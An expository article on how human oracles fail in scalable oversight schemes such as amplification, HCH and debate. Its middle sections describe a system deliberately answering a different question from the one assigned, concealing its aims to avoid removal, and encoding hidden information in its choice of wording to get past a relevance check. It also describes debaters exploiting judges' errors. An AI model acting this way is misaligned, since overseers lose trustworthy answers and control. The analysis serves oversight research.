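# How human oracles fail in scalable oversight protocols

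## What a human oracle is and where protocols use one

Scalable oversight is a family of methods for supervising AI systems on tasks that a human cannot judge directly. *Measuring progress on scalable oversight for large language models* (2022) describes the problem as supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task needs. Many of the methods reduce a hard question to smaller ones, ask a person some of those, and assume the answers are correct. This person is called a human oracle, written H. The term comes from complexity theory, the study of how hard computational problems are, where an oracle is a box that returns answers by unspecified means.

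### Why direct feedback runs out

To train a model on human feedback, developers usually either have a person demonstrate a task for the model to imitate, or have a person rate the model's attempts and train it to earn high ratings. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) point out in *AI safety via debate* that rating works for some tasks people can't demonstrate. For example, someone who can't steer a robot through a backflip can still see whether it did one. But rating fails when an answer contains a flaw too subtle for the rater to notice.

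Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, call such tasks "beyond human scale" and give the example of choosing between two designs for a public transit system. A model that imitates human judgments of the designs will copy their errors, and data on how transit systems turn out take about ten years to arrive.

Where human rating is unreliable, training on it may also do harm. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) discusses tasks that lack clear criteria and on which human judgment is systematically flawed. Training on human approval rewards work for looking correct, so the remaining mistakes tend to be the ones reviewers are least likely to catch.

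### Amplification and HCH

In amplification, H receives a hard question Q and may consult copies of a model. H asks a subquestion Q₁, reads the model's answer A₁, asks another, and after k rounds writes an answer A to Q. The next step, distillation, trains the model to produce A directly from Q, without the subquestions. The improved model then assists H, and the cycle repeats. At first the model answers at random, so H is effectively working alone, and the model learns the simple answers that H can give unaided. H can then use the model's help to answer slightly harder questions, and the model learns those answers too.

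Christiano and colleagues tested the scheme on five algorithmic puzzles, such as finding the distance between two points in a network. The model learned almost as fast as one trained on the true answers. However, a hand-written program, not a person, played H, and it always split the puzzles correctly. The researchers acknowledge that the experiments do not show whether humans can split up interesting real questions.

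HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH", is the idealised version. In *Humans Consulting HCH*, Paul Christiano (paulfchristiano, 2018) imagines a man named Hugh with a machine that answers any question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine. Hugh is therefore consulting a copy of himself, who can consult further copies, forming a tree of Hughs. The tree has to end somewhere, because if every Hugh passes his question on unchanged, no one answers it, and Christiano agrees in the comments that the definition then no longer picks out a single answer. It works if each Hugh answers what he can and splits the rest into smaller pieces. It is unclear how far this would go. Christiano guessed, in reply to a commenter, that ten levels of ten queries, with a day of thought at each step, might take a person from no calculus to general relativity. The commenter replied that a day is too short to become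 fluent even in calculus.

### One question as a tree

In a simplified version of the transit example, a city must choose between a tram and a bus line and has 500 million to spend over thirty years. The top claim holds only if both claims below it hold, and so on down to four questions that a person can answer.

- The city should build the tram.
  - Riders do better with the tram.
    - *Waiting:* the tram comes every 6 minutes and the bus every 9. Does the tram come more often?
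    - *Hospital:* only the bus stops at the hospital. Do riders gain more from the more frequent tram than they lose by missing that stop?
  - The tram costs no more than 500 million.
    - *Building:* a similar line elsewhere cost 400 million. Is it a fair guide to this one?
    - *Vehicles:* the upkeep budget is 80 million. Does it include new vehicles?

In this example, the correct answers are yes, yes, yes and no. New vehicles would add 60 million, the total is 540 million, and the city should build the bus line. In HCH, or in amplification with the tree written out in full, H answers all four questions at the leaves and the answers pass back up the tree.

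Debate uses the same tree but shows H only part of it. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers, a judge picks the winner, and one side's gain is the other's loss. Suppose Alice argues for the tram and Bob for the bus. Alice states her claim and the two claims that support it. Bob has to say which of the two is false, and he picks the one about cost. Alice then gives her two supports for the cost claim, and Bob picks the one about vehicles. H sees only this one of the four leaves and checks it by reading the upkeep budget. The budget includes no vehicles, so Bob wins.

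Checking one leaf is enough to judge the whole tree because of how the claims depend on each other. If the top claim is false, at least one claim beneath it is also false, and Bob can keep choosing false claims until he reaches a false leaf. If the top claim is true, every leaf is true, so Bob has no false leaf to find. Irving and colleagues use the same method to count the primes below a large number. Alice gives the total and the count for each half of the range, Bob picks the half he disputes, and they keep halving until the judge has a single number to test.

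"AI Safety via Debate" supports debate with an analogy from complexity theory. The analogy replaces the human judge with an algorithm H that returns true or false and runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. Asking H directly answers questions of the form H(q), the class P. If a model may supply a supporting answer x for H to check, the form becomes ∃x H(q, x), the class NP. An opponent's reply y makes it ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y), and each further turn adds another quantifier. With polynomially many turns, debate can decide any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. The result assumes that both debaters play perfectly and that H is exactly the right algorithm for the problem. The paper treats whether people are good enough judges as an empirical question.

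Experimenters often compare debate with consultancy, in which one AI system argues for one answer and a judge decides whether to accept it. Because no second system argues against the consultant, the judge hears about a point the consultant leaves out only by thinking to ask. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarizes three experimental papers, with human and AI judges, in which judges did worse under consultancy than under debate when the consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time.

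### Answerer, judge and source of training data

H answers the questions itself at the leaves of the full tree, but judges arguments in debate and consultancy. A judge doesn't have to know the answer beforehand, but does have to be able to reject a bad argument for a wrong answer.

H also provides training data. Human time is expensive, so designers train a second model to predict what H would say and then mostly consult that model. Christiano and colleagues train a "human predictor" that learns how H splits questions and combines answers. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), the formal oracle stands for both the person and the prediction. The verifier, the part of the protocol that checks the debate, queries an actual rater, while the debaters rely on their own forecasts of what a rater would say. Mistakes can therefore come from the rater or from the prediction of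 the rater. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, ask for separate evidence that the human input is close enough to the truth and that the simulated judge is close enough to the human.

Buhl and colleagues also let H be an average or a sample of several judges instead of one person, and they suggest giving judges suitable tools. That may matter for a leaf like the one on building costs, where competent engineers could disagree. Bowkis and colleagues object that existing protocols assume a single human can give a clear and correct judgment on every subtask, when some subtasks will remain hard to judge. They still think splitting a task is worthwhile as long as each part is easier to judge than the whole, but they consider it an open question how often this is true.

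### What the formal model assumes

Theorists write the human oracle as H: X → ΔY, where X is the set of questions, Y is the set of possible answers, and ΔY is the set of probability distributions over Y. Given a question x, the human's reply is a random draw from H(x). For the building question, H(x) might be "yes" with probability 0.8 and "no" with probability 0.2, since answers vary between people and the same person may answer differently on another day. H can also represent a panel with a library and a calculator.

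Protocols rely on assumptions that the notation leaves out. They assume that the reply addresses the question, because they record whatever H returns for x as an answer to x. They assume that x was a sensible thing to ask. H has to return something for every member of X, so even a question with a false premise gets an answer unless the designer includes a reply such as "cannot say" in Y. (Similarly, in the puzzles used by Christiano and colleagues, H returns a question mark if the subanswers conflict or settle nothing.) Protocols also assume that the reply is informative, although a person who says "yes" to everything is still a valid function from X to ΔY. Finally, the distribution depends on x alone, so this H has no memory of earlier questions and no view about why a question is being asked.

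### Kinds of error and kinds of question

If H occasionally misreads a 6 as a 9 in the waiting question, the error is random, and taking the majority of several independent replies makes it less likely. If each reply is right with probability 0.9, the majority of three is right with probability 0.972. A systematic error recurs when someone asks the same question again. Suppose the upkeep budget has a line headed "fleet provision", which pays for cleaning and repairs, but most readers think it covers new vehicles. If each reply is right with probability 0.4, the majority of three is right with probability 0.352, and a larger panel does even worse. Buhl and colleagues expect random errors to cancel out over the course of training, so they worry only about systematic ones.

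A systematic error matters more when the questions that trigger it come up often. The natural distribution is the mix of questions people ordinarily receive. In a city transit office's mail, for example, budgets with a misleading "fleet provision" line are rare. The induced distribution is the mix that reaches H after the protocol's AI systems have been trained, and it can be quite different.

In a small experiment by Irving and colleagues, the judge was an image classifier trained to identify handwritten digits from six randomly selected pixels. It was right 59.4% of the time, and its errors were spread fairly widely across the digits. When two debaters, one honest and one lying, took turns choosing which pixels to reveal, the same judge's accuracy rose to 88.9%. But the lies that still worked clustered on 8 and 9, because the liar could pass off a 5 as an 8, or a 4 as a 9. Irving and colleagues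 attribute this to a rule that debaters could reveal only nonzero pixels, which prevented the honest debater from showing a gap where an 8 would have ink. Only the selection of pixels had changed, not the judge. Similarly, a person who is wrong on one ordinary question in a hundred could be wrong on most of the questions that skilled debaters choose, so a low error rate on everyday questions doesn't by itself guarantee a low error rate in a debate. Some protocols therefore include a bound on the human oracle's errors.

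### Four failures on one tree

In one version of the earlier tram example, the model's own answer favours the tram because it doesn't account for the missing vehicles. A careful H corrects the model by answering yes, yes, yes and no. Small changes to the example produce each failure on its own.

H may answer a different question from the one H receives in the protocol (the assigned question). At the hospital leaf, the assigned question is what riders gain and lose. H instead considers what a decent city owes to the sick, and answers no. H has thought carefully about a hard question, and no debater has steered H towards this answer. H's reply about the vehicles still corrects the model. The city also gets the right recommendation, because the tram fails on cost anyway, but H's answer adds a false statement about riders to the training data.

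The waiting leaf is trivial for H to answer, so a sound reply carries almost no information. H fails here by giving a reply that distorts training. For example, H might write "yes" and then, having nothing else to contribute, add a complaint about whoever drew up the timetable. All four leaves are still answered correctly, but a model that trains on such replies may learn to attach complaints to simple answers.

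It is also possible that the output is no better with H's replies than without them. In a variant of the story, the model has already noticed the missing vehicles and recommends the bus. H cannot make sense of the budget, accepts the model's reading, and gives four plain, correct replies. *Confirmation Bias*, by Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, reanalyses earlier work that had seemed to show a benefit from a simple oversight protocol. It suggests that a similar strategy, answering when one knows the answer and otherwise deferring to the language model, probably contributed to that result.

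Judge hacking means winning a judge's approval by exploiting the judge's errors instead of by being right. It requires a systematic error and a system that has learned to exploit it. Suppose H misreads "fleet provision" as before, and Alice discovers over many training debates that H accepts budgets with this heading. She now presents the upkeep budget under that heading, Bob challenges it, H says that it includes new vehicles, and the tram wins. H has answered the exact question asked, which was not trivial. H may still be useful for catching Alice's other false claims, much as the digit judge became more accurate overall while the liar kept winning with 8s and 9s.

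## Answering a question other than the one assigned

In the tram example, H's "no" at the hospital leaf answers a question about the city's duties instead of the assigned question about riders. H may have misread the question, or may have understood it, seen that a truthful "yes" would help a tram line that leaves patients stranded, and said "no" on purpose.

A human oracle, H, may answer a different question by accident or on purpose, and the reply looks the same in the training data either way. Clearer wording could keep H from misunderstanding the question, but it wouldn't prevent a deliberate "no", because H already knew what the question meant.

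### Why a well-meaning human might ignore the question

HCH, as paulfchristiano defined it, copies whatever the human would do with a question, and that includes changing the subject. In a later online discussion, a critic of HCH argued on these grounds that a successful copy will sometimes leave its task undone. Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

- *Shared values:* the designers picked H because H wants roughly what they want.
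- *Agency:* H gives whichever reply H expects to do the most good, whether or not it answers the assigned question.
- *Conflict:* sometimes a reply that doesn't answer the question does more good than one that does, and H can tell.
- *Faithful copying:* the model does what H would do, in these cases as in all others.

If all four hold, the model will sometimes ignore the assigned question, and it will do so because training worked.

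The critic illustrated this with a deliberately contrived case. H receives the question "What is the capital of France?" and knows that replying "42" will save the world and that any other reply will doom it. H replies "42", and so does a faithful copy of H. A copy that replied "Paris" would be correct, but hardly anyone would say that it shared human values.

The critic used the case to distinguish two properties that people often confuse. A system has task alignment if it reliably works on the task it receives, in the most well-meaning way it can. It has value alignment if it does what people would want it to do. Usually the same behaviour satisfies both, but they conflict when people would not want the system to do its task. Task alignment is also unclear when it is unclear what counts as working on the task. If a man asks a librarian for a book on treating snakebite and the librarian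 calls an ambulance, it is debatable whether the librarian has abandoned the task or understood it.

If the task was always to give the best response to a piece of text, then "42" counts as doing the task and the conflict disappears, but HCH no longer answers questions. A protocol that records the reply to x as an answer to x will record that the capital of France is 42. The critic applied the same reasoning to debate, where the judge might pick the reply that would do the most good over the one that better answers the question.

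### The better question

In a more realistic case, someone asks a poor question. Suppose an accurate answer to the best question H can think of would improve the world 1,000 times as much as an accurate answer to the one asked. If H shares the questioner's values, H has a reason to answer the better question. H could try to answer both, but the critic thought the original question would likely rank behind perhaps 100,000 more important ones.

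H would need little confidence in a substitute question to justify answering it. Suppose a direct answer is worth 1 unit, and a substitute is worth 1,000 units if H is right that it is the better question and nothing if H is wrong. Substituting then has the higher expected value whenever H's chance of being right is above 1 in 1,000. If a mistaken substitute also misleads the questioner, for a loss of 50 units, the threshold rises to 51 in 1,050, or about 5%. An H who is wrong about nine substitutes out of ten would still do better on average by substituting, but the questioner would never get an answer to the original question.

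The arithmetic leaves out the effect on later questions. Once questioners know that H substitutes freely, they can't rely on any reply, so H's answers do much less good than dependable ones would. An H who accounts for this will substitute less often, though "42" would still be worth it.

Watching H in an ordinary office may not reveal any of this. As the critic pointed out, knowing that someone wouldn't do something doesn't tell you whether they would do it if they had a trillion dollars. Values may carry over from H to HCH, but plans depend on resources, and each copy of H in the tree can call on an enormous amount of thinking. An H who would never mislead people for its own sake might still do so if disaster were close and there were no time to persuade them honestly.

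### Whether an obedient assistant would be enough

A defender of HCH replied that the first system built this way is meant to be a research assistant for people working on AI alignment, so it doesn't have to be wise about which questions matter. A meek assistant that works on whatever they ask, including badly chosen questions, would be good enough. They could use it to design a second generation of systems that could deal with the problem of badly chosen questions.

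The critic had no objection to a meek assistant, but saw no reason to expect amplification to produce one. The usual argument that amplification is safe is that the model imitates a human whom the designers trust. A model that stays on task when the human wouldn't is no longer imitating the human in those cases. Its safety there needs a separate argument, and the critic had not found anyone who supplied one.

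The critic knew of one attempted solution, which was that the assistant will become useful enough before H ever has a strong reason to depart from the task. But the assistant is meant to produce something important. Suppose it has to supply the information that lets a team complete a powerful general AI system. For most of the project, H has no reason to do anything except answer. As the project nears its goal, a great deal suddenly depends on what H writes. Slow progress wouldn't help much, because if H can foresee that a reply will change the world, the reply matters about as much whether the change takes two minutes or two years.

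### Christiano's reply

Christiano (2021) had already responded to a version of this worry in *AMA*, a question-and-answer session about alignment research. He mostly didn't think it was a major issue, though he said he wasn't sure exactly where he disagreed.

He answered in part that H is a working process rather than a lone person with a secret. He compared it to the way companies already collect training data, with outside contractors, discussions between the contractors and the model's designers, and further discussions where contractors disagree. His proposals also don't require H to be especially wise or creative, or to make many value judgments. H helps build a process that responds sensibly to evidence, and leaves most of the work to that process.

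He also expected developers to collect human data on the kinds of questions that matter, so a question that gave H a powerful reason to abandon the task would reach real people whom the developers know and work with. He compared this to the model's outputs offering the staff payments or extorting them. The developers would count that as a bad outcome in itself, flag models that did it repeatedly, and coach the staff on the difficult cases.

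Christiano accepted that H makes systematic errors and that these can be worse than random ones. But he saw a large gap between such errors and a tree that pursues harmful goals. He was more concerned about whether outputs heavily optimised by training could make H behave badly. He thought the motives of the people involved were a small part of that problem and differences in their competence mattered more.

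The person who raised the worry was only partly persuaded. They thought that a developer who wants to teach a model some behaviour actually teaches it whatever the human process produces while trying to demonstrate that behaviour. If the process sometimes departs from the intended behaviour, the model might infer the motives behind it from the pattern of departures. Part of the process might also want to use its replies for something more beneficial, and answer directly only to avoid being removed from the project. The data would then contain no departures, but the model would still be learning from someone who is hiding what they want. The questioner was confused about how to make this precise, and thought the worry might disappear under closer examination.

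### How much of the argument survives

No two people have exactly the same values, so H will share the designers' values only approximately. The premise about shared values still matters less than it appears to, because this difference doesn't make H more likely to stick to the assigned task. But when H does depart from the task, H may be pursuing something the designers don't want.

A single example is enough to show that conflicts exist. But H also has to recognise the conflict, and splitting up a question hides much of the information H would need to do so. Someone who sees only a subquestion can't tell what else depends on the answer, while someone at the top of the tree reads the whole question and may be able to guess who is asking and why. Deliberate departures from the assigned question are therefore probably more common near the top, and when the question is obviously consequential.

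Agency is the premise that fails most often in ordinary life. People routinely answer questions they consider pointless because it is their job, because they gave their word, or because they think an office works better when people do. Staff who can discuss difficult cases with the designers, as Christiano describes, have even less reason to act alone. These habits probably hold when the stakes are ordinary, but they would not hold in the "42" case, and it would be disturbing if they did.

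HCH copies H faithfully by definition. A trained model does so only on questions similar to those in its training data, and nobody can collect thousands of examples of H deciding whether to save the world. The training data therefore don't determine whether the model will carry over H's habit of answering to such questions, or carry over H's reasons for answering and drop the habit when those reasons no longer apply.

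The argument shows that imitating a good person does not guarantee that a trained model will stick to its task, though not that the model will ignore it. That is enough to support the critic's rejoinder. Christiano's points are reasons to expect fewer deliberate departures during data collection, when the staff can talk to someone. They apply less to a finished tree that receives a very important question.

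### Answering the wrong question by accident

H can also answer a different question without any motive to do so. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) used language models in place of human judges. They converted nine sets of test questions into choices between the correct answer and a randomly selected wrong one, and drew 128 questions from each set. A strong model, Gemini Pro 1.5, argued, and the same model and three weaker ones judged.

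One of the nine sets was TruthfulQA, a collection of adversarially chosen questions that test truthfulness. On this set the judge has the same information as the debaters, so its errors can't come from a withheld source text. Of 12 failures on TruthfulQA, six were reportedly caused by an ambiguous question and two by an inattentive judge.

In the tram example, the question "Does the tram come more often?" is ambiguous. It may refer to the timetable or to how often trams actually arrive. A judge who has heard evidence about late trams may answer no and be right about actual arrivals. If the answer key follows the timetable, the protocol marks that answer wrong.

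Twelve cases are too few to estimate a rate. If they were a random sample of failures, six out of 12 would be compatible with a true share from about 21% to 79%, and two out of 12 with a share from about 2% to 48%. All 12 are also failures, with no correct answers for comparison. If half of the questions that judges got right were ambiguous too, ambiguity might not explain the errors. People who write questions to catch careless answerers may also write more ambiguous ones than a protocol would generate.

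The finding on ambiguity probably applies to people to some extent, because a human judge would read the same ambiguous wording. People might interpret it differently, since they are practised at guessing what a speaker meant. But a person who had to choose between two answers also couldn't reply that the question has two meanings.

The finding on inattention is much weaker evidence about people. A language model doesn't get bored or tired, so it probably overlooks part of an argument for different reasons than a contractor on the two-hundredth question of the afternoon. Kenton and colleagues suspect that their judges were at a disadvantage because developers mostly fine-tune models to answer questions directly, so the models are less familiar with judging debates. They suggest studies with human judges as a comparison. The experiment provides no evidence about deliberate departure from the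 assigned question, because judges could only choose between two set answers and had no way to substitute another question.

Small misreadings can also accumulate in a deep tree. Each person understands the words a little differently, writes subquestions based on that understanding, and passes them on to someone who does the same. If each step independently preserves the intended meaning with probability 0.95, the meaning survives ten steps with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60. Every person may have given a reasonable answer to the question as they understood it.

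### Patterns that reinforce themselves

Some departures from the assigned question encourage others of the same kind, unlike independent misreadings, which differ from one another. Suppose someone deep in an HCH tree ignores the assigned question, replies that the person at the top urgently needs to know about X, and gives an argument. The person one level up has to decide whether to include this in the next reply. If the message is gripping, that person passes it on, whether or not it is true.

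A tree with ten levels and ten questions per person has 10 billion leaves. If one leaf in 1,000 returns a dull irrelevant remark, and each person above passes on such a remark with probability 0.1, then ten million of these remarks start at the leaves and an average of 0.001 reach the top. If one leaf in a billion returns a gripping irrelevant message, and each person passes it on with probability 0.9, then only ten start at the leaves, but an average of between three and four reach the top. The gripping message is a million times rarer than the dull one at the leaves and about 3,500 times more common at the top, although nobody in the tree intended to promote it.

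Patterns can also spread down from a question to its subquestions. A person who has started to adopt a particular view of a question writes subquestions that assume it, and the answers come back in the same terms. A short reply can pass on a worldview without stating all of it, as long as it leads the reader to ask a question whose answer will continue the process. Limits on message length are therefore less protective than they might appear.

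One participant in these discussions compared such patterns to attractors, the states that a physical system settles into and returns to after a small disturbance. A pattern that survives many levels has to recover from small changes, because each person will alter it slightly. Flashing lights that hypnotised viewers into passing them on would be unlikely to last, since a small copying error would break the effect. Durable patterns are more likely to resemble exaggerated ordinary human behaviour, such as moral urgency, loyalty to a cause, or blaming somebody else's subanswer when a conclusion turns out to be wrong. They can arise without a hostile party designing them, but changing the structure of the tree may be enough to remove them.

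Sceptics about HCH often support this view by citing the failures of human organisations, but the comparison is open to dispute. Economists mostly explain waste within and between firms by people's conflicting interests. Copies of a single person have no such conflict, and in theory their labour is free. One sceptic replied that start-ups of about 20 people who trusted each other still had many coordination problems, because it is hard to know how much work a request will make for someone else or whose contribution led to a success. People also tend to unintentionally play down evidence against their own answers, and copies of a person would share that tendency.

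Shared values would remove some of the failures seen in organisations, but selection for gripping messages would remain because it doesn't depend on anyone's interests. This selection might be weaker if people in the tree could test a good share of their subquestions by experiment, since the results could show that a gripping message was false.

### A written rulebook

The defender of HCH proposed the most direct safeguard, which is to give H a rulebook before training. Its main purpose is to protect against questions that might change H's goals. An extreme example is an apparently sound proof that H will be tortured unless H replies in a particular way. The rulebook might forbid H to run open-ended computer searches that could turn up such a proof, and tell H to decline political questions. A model trained on an H who follows the rules should learn to follow them too.

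A related proposal goes further and uses a trained worker in place of a complete list of instructions. In principle, a safety team could write down 100 million possible questions and the correct way to split each one. Because that is impractical, the team instead writes a manual and trains a worker to apply it, just as a trained translator replaces an impossibly long list of translated sentences. The team can then study how workers use the manual and predict what they will do. The manual can also define terms and give examples of how to read a question, which should reduce accidental misreadings.

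A manual works less well against deliberate departures. For any fixed set of rules, there are situations in which a decent person ought to break them, and the "42" case is one. If no such situation comes up in training, the data are consistent with both following the rule and breaking it, and different models may do either. A manual also weakens one reason for imitating a human, which was that human judgment would cope with problems the designers hadn't foreseen. The more closely H follows the manual, the more the designers have to foresee. A worker with a manual can still notice a typing error in a question and answer it sensibly, but the manual is meant to prevent the worker from noticing that the question itself is a mistake and acting on that.

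### Checking that the reply fits the question

A protocol could also test whether each reply addresses its question and reject those that don't. This test would reject "42" as an answer to "What is the capital of France?", but it would accept H's "no" at the hospital leaf, because "no" is a valid reply to a yes-or-no question. To detect that H had answered a different question, the protocol would also have to ask for H's reasons.

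When a reader can see H's reasons, the check should work fairly well on accidental misreadings. If H first restates the question in different words, the reader can compare the two versions and see that H has started to discuss the city's duties. H has no reason to hide an accidental misreading and will probably welcome the correction.

An H who deliberately answers a different question has a reason to conceal it. Suppose H still believes that only "42" can save the world, and the check accepts only replies that name a city. H will look for a way to send the number within the rules. If 100 different sentences would all count as saying "Paris", H's choice among them can convey any two-digit number to a reader who knows the code. In general, a choice among n acceptable replies can carry up to log₂ n bits of other information, so only a check that allowed a single wording would prevent H from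 sending any.

The check therefore keeps more replies on task by making the alternatives less effective, but it doesn't change what H wants. A model that learns from these replies learns from someone who complies because the check leaves no better option, and it may do something else where the check is absent or easy to fool. The critic compared this to keeping an AI system in a box, which restricts what the system can do without changing what it would do if it got out.

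Another suggestion is to check how H arrived at a reply. A second copy of H reads the first copy's working notes for signs of bad faith, and the protocol discards the work of any copy that fails the inspection. This requires roughly twice the resources. It might catch a copy that a bad argument has converted, provided that reading the notes doesn't convert the second copy as well. It doesn't help against a departure that H would endorse. If H would reply "42", the second copy would agree with the notes and approve the reply.

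### A separate channel for better questions

The remaining safeguard is to give H a separate place for objections. The reply form could have two boxes, one for the answer to the assigned question and one for remarks such as "you should be asking something else". Unlike a relevance check, this gives H less reason to answer a different question. If H sees a question worth 1,000 times more, H can answer the assigned one, name the better one in the second box, and lose only a little time. The protocol trains only on the first box, which keeps the remarks out of the answers. The conversations between contractors and designers that Christiano describes already work somewhat like this while people are producing the data.

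H has to believe that someone will read the second box and act on it. A contractor whose last 50 suggestions got no response may go back to putting them in the answer. But if the designers act on every suggestion, the system is choosing the questions as well as answering them, and the people are carrying out its programme. The critic raised the same problem about asking HCH which question to put to it next. Letting the system choose might be acceptable if the designers already knew that it shared their values, but they are using the protocol partly because they don't know.

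A second box also doesn't help when H objects to giving the answer at all. Suppose H is asked for the last missing step in building a powerful AI system and believes that the people asking will misuse the system. H can explain this in the second box but will be no more willing to fill in the first. H will leave the first box blank if the protocol allows it, and may write something false if it doesn't.

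## Trivial questions and their effect on training

Some questions are trivial, such as whether a tram every 6 minutes comes more often than a bus every 9. The answer is obvious and nothing important seems to depend on it, so a person has little motive to deliberately answer anything other than what was asked. But H can still do harm when answering trivial questions, because a protocol may train on every reply, and splitting up hard questions produces many trivial ones.

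### Why trees fill up with easy questions

Whoever splits a question does so until each piece is easy enough to answer without help. Often nobody can tell in advance which pieces contain a difficulty, so it is safer to ask about everything, including things that are almost certainly fine. The final pieces, called leaves, also outnumber the questions above them. If each question is split into ten over three rounds, the tree has 1,000 leaves and only 111 questions above them.

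In amplification, each question and H's reply can become an example for the model to imitate. The model learns less from an example when it could already predict the reply. If it gives "yes" a probability of p, a reliable yes-or-no reply carries −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits of information on average. That is 1 bit when p is 0.5 and 0.08 bits when p is 0.99. Sound replies to trivial questions therefore teach the model almost nothing, and most of what it could still learn from such questions comes from unsound replies.

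### Ten bad replies in a thousand

Suppose that 1% of H's replies are aberrant, meaning that a careful person would not have given them. H might click at random, make a joke or add a complaint. Over 1,000 leaves, H would give ten aberrant replies on average. If they occur independently, the chance of none is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.00004, so at least one is almost certain.

The 1% is an assumption, but such replies do occur in commercial training work. *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work* (International Business Times) relays an interview with a contractor who had trained models for several firms. The contractor felt guilty about the work and either chose between outputs at random or deliberately picked the worst one.

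Whether wrong replies affect the final answer depends on how the protocol combines the answers to the leaf questions. Suppose people are asked whether each of a city's 1,000 bus stops has a ramp. If the top question is what share of stops have ramps, ten wrong replies change the answer by at most one percentage point. If the top question is whether every stop has a ramp, and every stop does, a single wrong "no" makes the answer wrong. Asking three people about each stop and taking the majority cuts the error rate per stop from 1% to about 0.03%, but there is still a 26% chance of at least one error, and the protocol now needs 3,000 replies.

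When replies are sentences, the person one level up decides what to pass on. As with gripping messages in an HCH tree, that person is more likely to pass on a remark that a ramp looks unsafe than a complaint about the stop's designer, even if the writer of the remark was guessing.

Errors may also cluster. Suppose people answer in sessions of 100 questions, and one session in 100 goes entirely wrong. The expected number of aberrant replies is still ten, but the chance of having any falls to 9.6%, and a failed session produces 100 bad replies at once. In a tree that splits ten ways, those 100 leaves could fill an entire branch below the top question. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, argue that stressful working conditions could shift many raters' judgments together, and that combining their replies might not cancel the shift. They present this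 as a possibility to audit for and have not measured it.

Even if the combining step discards an aberrant reply, the reply stays in the training data unless someone removes it.

### Remarks that nobody asked for

H may add something to a trivial reply to make it feel useful. How often a trained model repeats such additions depends partly on how it produces its answers. If the additions are scattered at random over 1% of the examples, a model that always gives its most probable reply will rarely repeat them, while one that samples replies in proportion to their probability will repeat them about 1% of the time. But if H adds a complaint to most replies about timetables, a reply with a complaint becomes the most probable one there, however rare complaints are overall. In the next round of amplification, H consults this model, sees complaints about timetables as normal, and may add more.

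This is an inference from how imitation works, not a result from an oversight experiment. Some related evidence comes from training that uses ratings. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an overview of training methods, lists a bias towards longer answers because they look more helpful. A rater with that bias would reward a model for padding a one-word answer. For debate, *Optimal play in human-judged Debate usually won't answer your question* predicts that outputs will get longer before they ignore the question altogether.

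### Missing the rare bad item

Suppose 990 of the 1,000 leaf claims are true and ten are false. After a few hundred true ones, H may stop reading carefully.

Psychologists have studied a similar problem in visual search, such as looking for a weapon in an X-ray of luggage. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes the founding experiment, by Wolfe and colleagues. People missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. If H missed false claims at the same rates, an average of 3 of the ten would pass instead of 0.7.

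Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. People could tell targets from other items about as well when targets were rare as when they were common, but they were much more willing to answer "absent". This shift towards "absent" averaged 1.8 standard deviations. The true figure may be smaller, because small studies reported larger shifts, which can be a sign of publication bias. Caruso and colleagues found no reliable difference between novices and professional searchers, so hiring experts might not solve the problem.

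The shift was also larger in experiments that told participants after every trial whether they had been right. When targets are rare, this feedback mostly confirms that "absent" was correct. A protocol that tells H their answer was correct after each easy question might therefore make H less likely to notice a false claim.

Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) offer a different explanation in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*. They analysed data from 60 people who each searched 1,420 displays for a letter T among Ls. The T appeared in 10% of displays for some participants and in 50% for others. After a quarter of the displays, the experimenters asked whether the participant had been thinking about the search. In most of their analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the extra misses when the T was rare. H may need shorter sessions if the cause is mind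 wandering, or more false claims to judge if H is adjusting to their rarity. The study doesn't settle which explanation is right, because it relies on people's own reports of their attention.

Finding a letter is also quite different from checking a claim about a budget, so we can only infer that H would miss false leaves for the same reasons. *Cognitive Science*, part of a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, presents how to keep a human auditor attentive as an open problem, because the auditor might see a stream of data that is nearly all fine. Debate should suffer less than amplification, because H sees only a leaf that one debater disputes, and disputed claims are probably often false.

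### Easy examples crowd out hard ones

Suppose 950 of the 1,000 leaves are trivial and 50 are hard. A model that answers every trivial question correctly and guesses on the hard ones, getting half of them right, scores 97.5%. Raising its success rate on the hard questions to 90% lifts the overall score only to 99.5%. Developers who look at the average may therefore struggle to tell whether the model has improved on the hard questions.

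Training is less sensitive to the number of easy examples than this suggests. A standard method penalises the model by −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to H's reply. A trivial question adds only 0.01 to the penalty if the model gave H's reply a probability of 99%, compared with 0.69 for a hard question where it gave 50%. If all the replies are sound, the 50 hard questions make up most of the penalty, so training keeps pushing the model to improve on them.

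This changes if ten of the trivial questions receive the aberrant reply, to which the model gave a 1% chance. Each of those replies adds a penalty of 4.6, so together they contribute 46, compared with 35 from the hard questions and about 9 from the remaining 940 trivial questions. Just over half of the penalty then comes from ten replies that the model should not imitate. The model can reduce that penalty by learning whatever happens to distinguish those ten questions, such as an unusual word in each. This example shows how aberrant replies could distort training, but the amount of damage would depend on the model and on how long it trains.

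Real preference data contain noise that changes the results. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) examined two datasets of human ratings. Removing highly inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on whether something was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. These were judgments about values, where people may have no settled opinion to report. That is less likely with a question about a ramp, so the figure shows that noise can survive a majority vote but is weak evidence of how often people get trivial questions wrong.

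### Handing the work to a language model

A bored worker can also paste the question into a chatbot. *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023) estimated that about 30% of workers did this on a text summarisation task. Asking workers not to use one and making it harder, for example by disabling copy and paste, cut the rate by about half.

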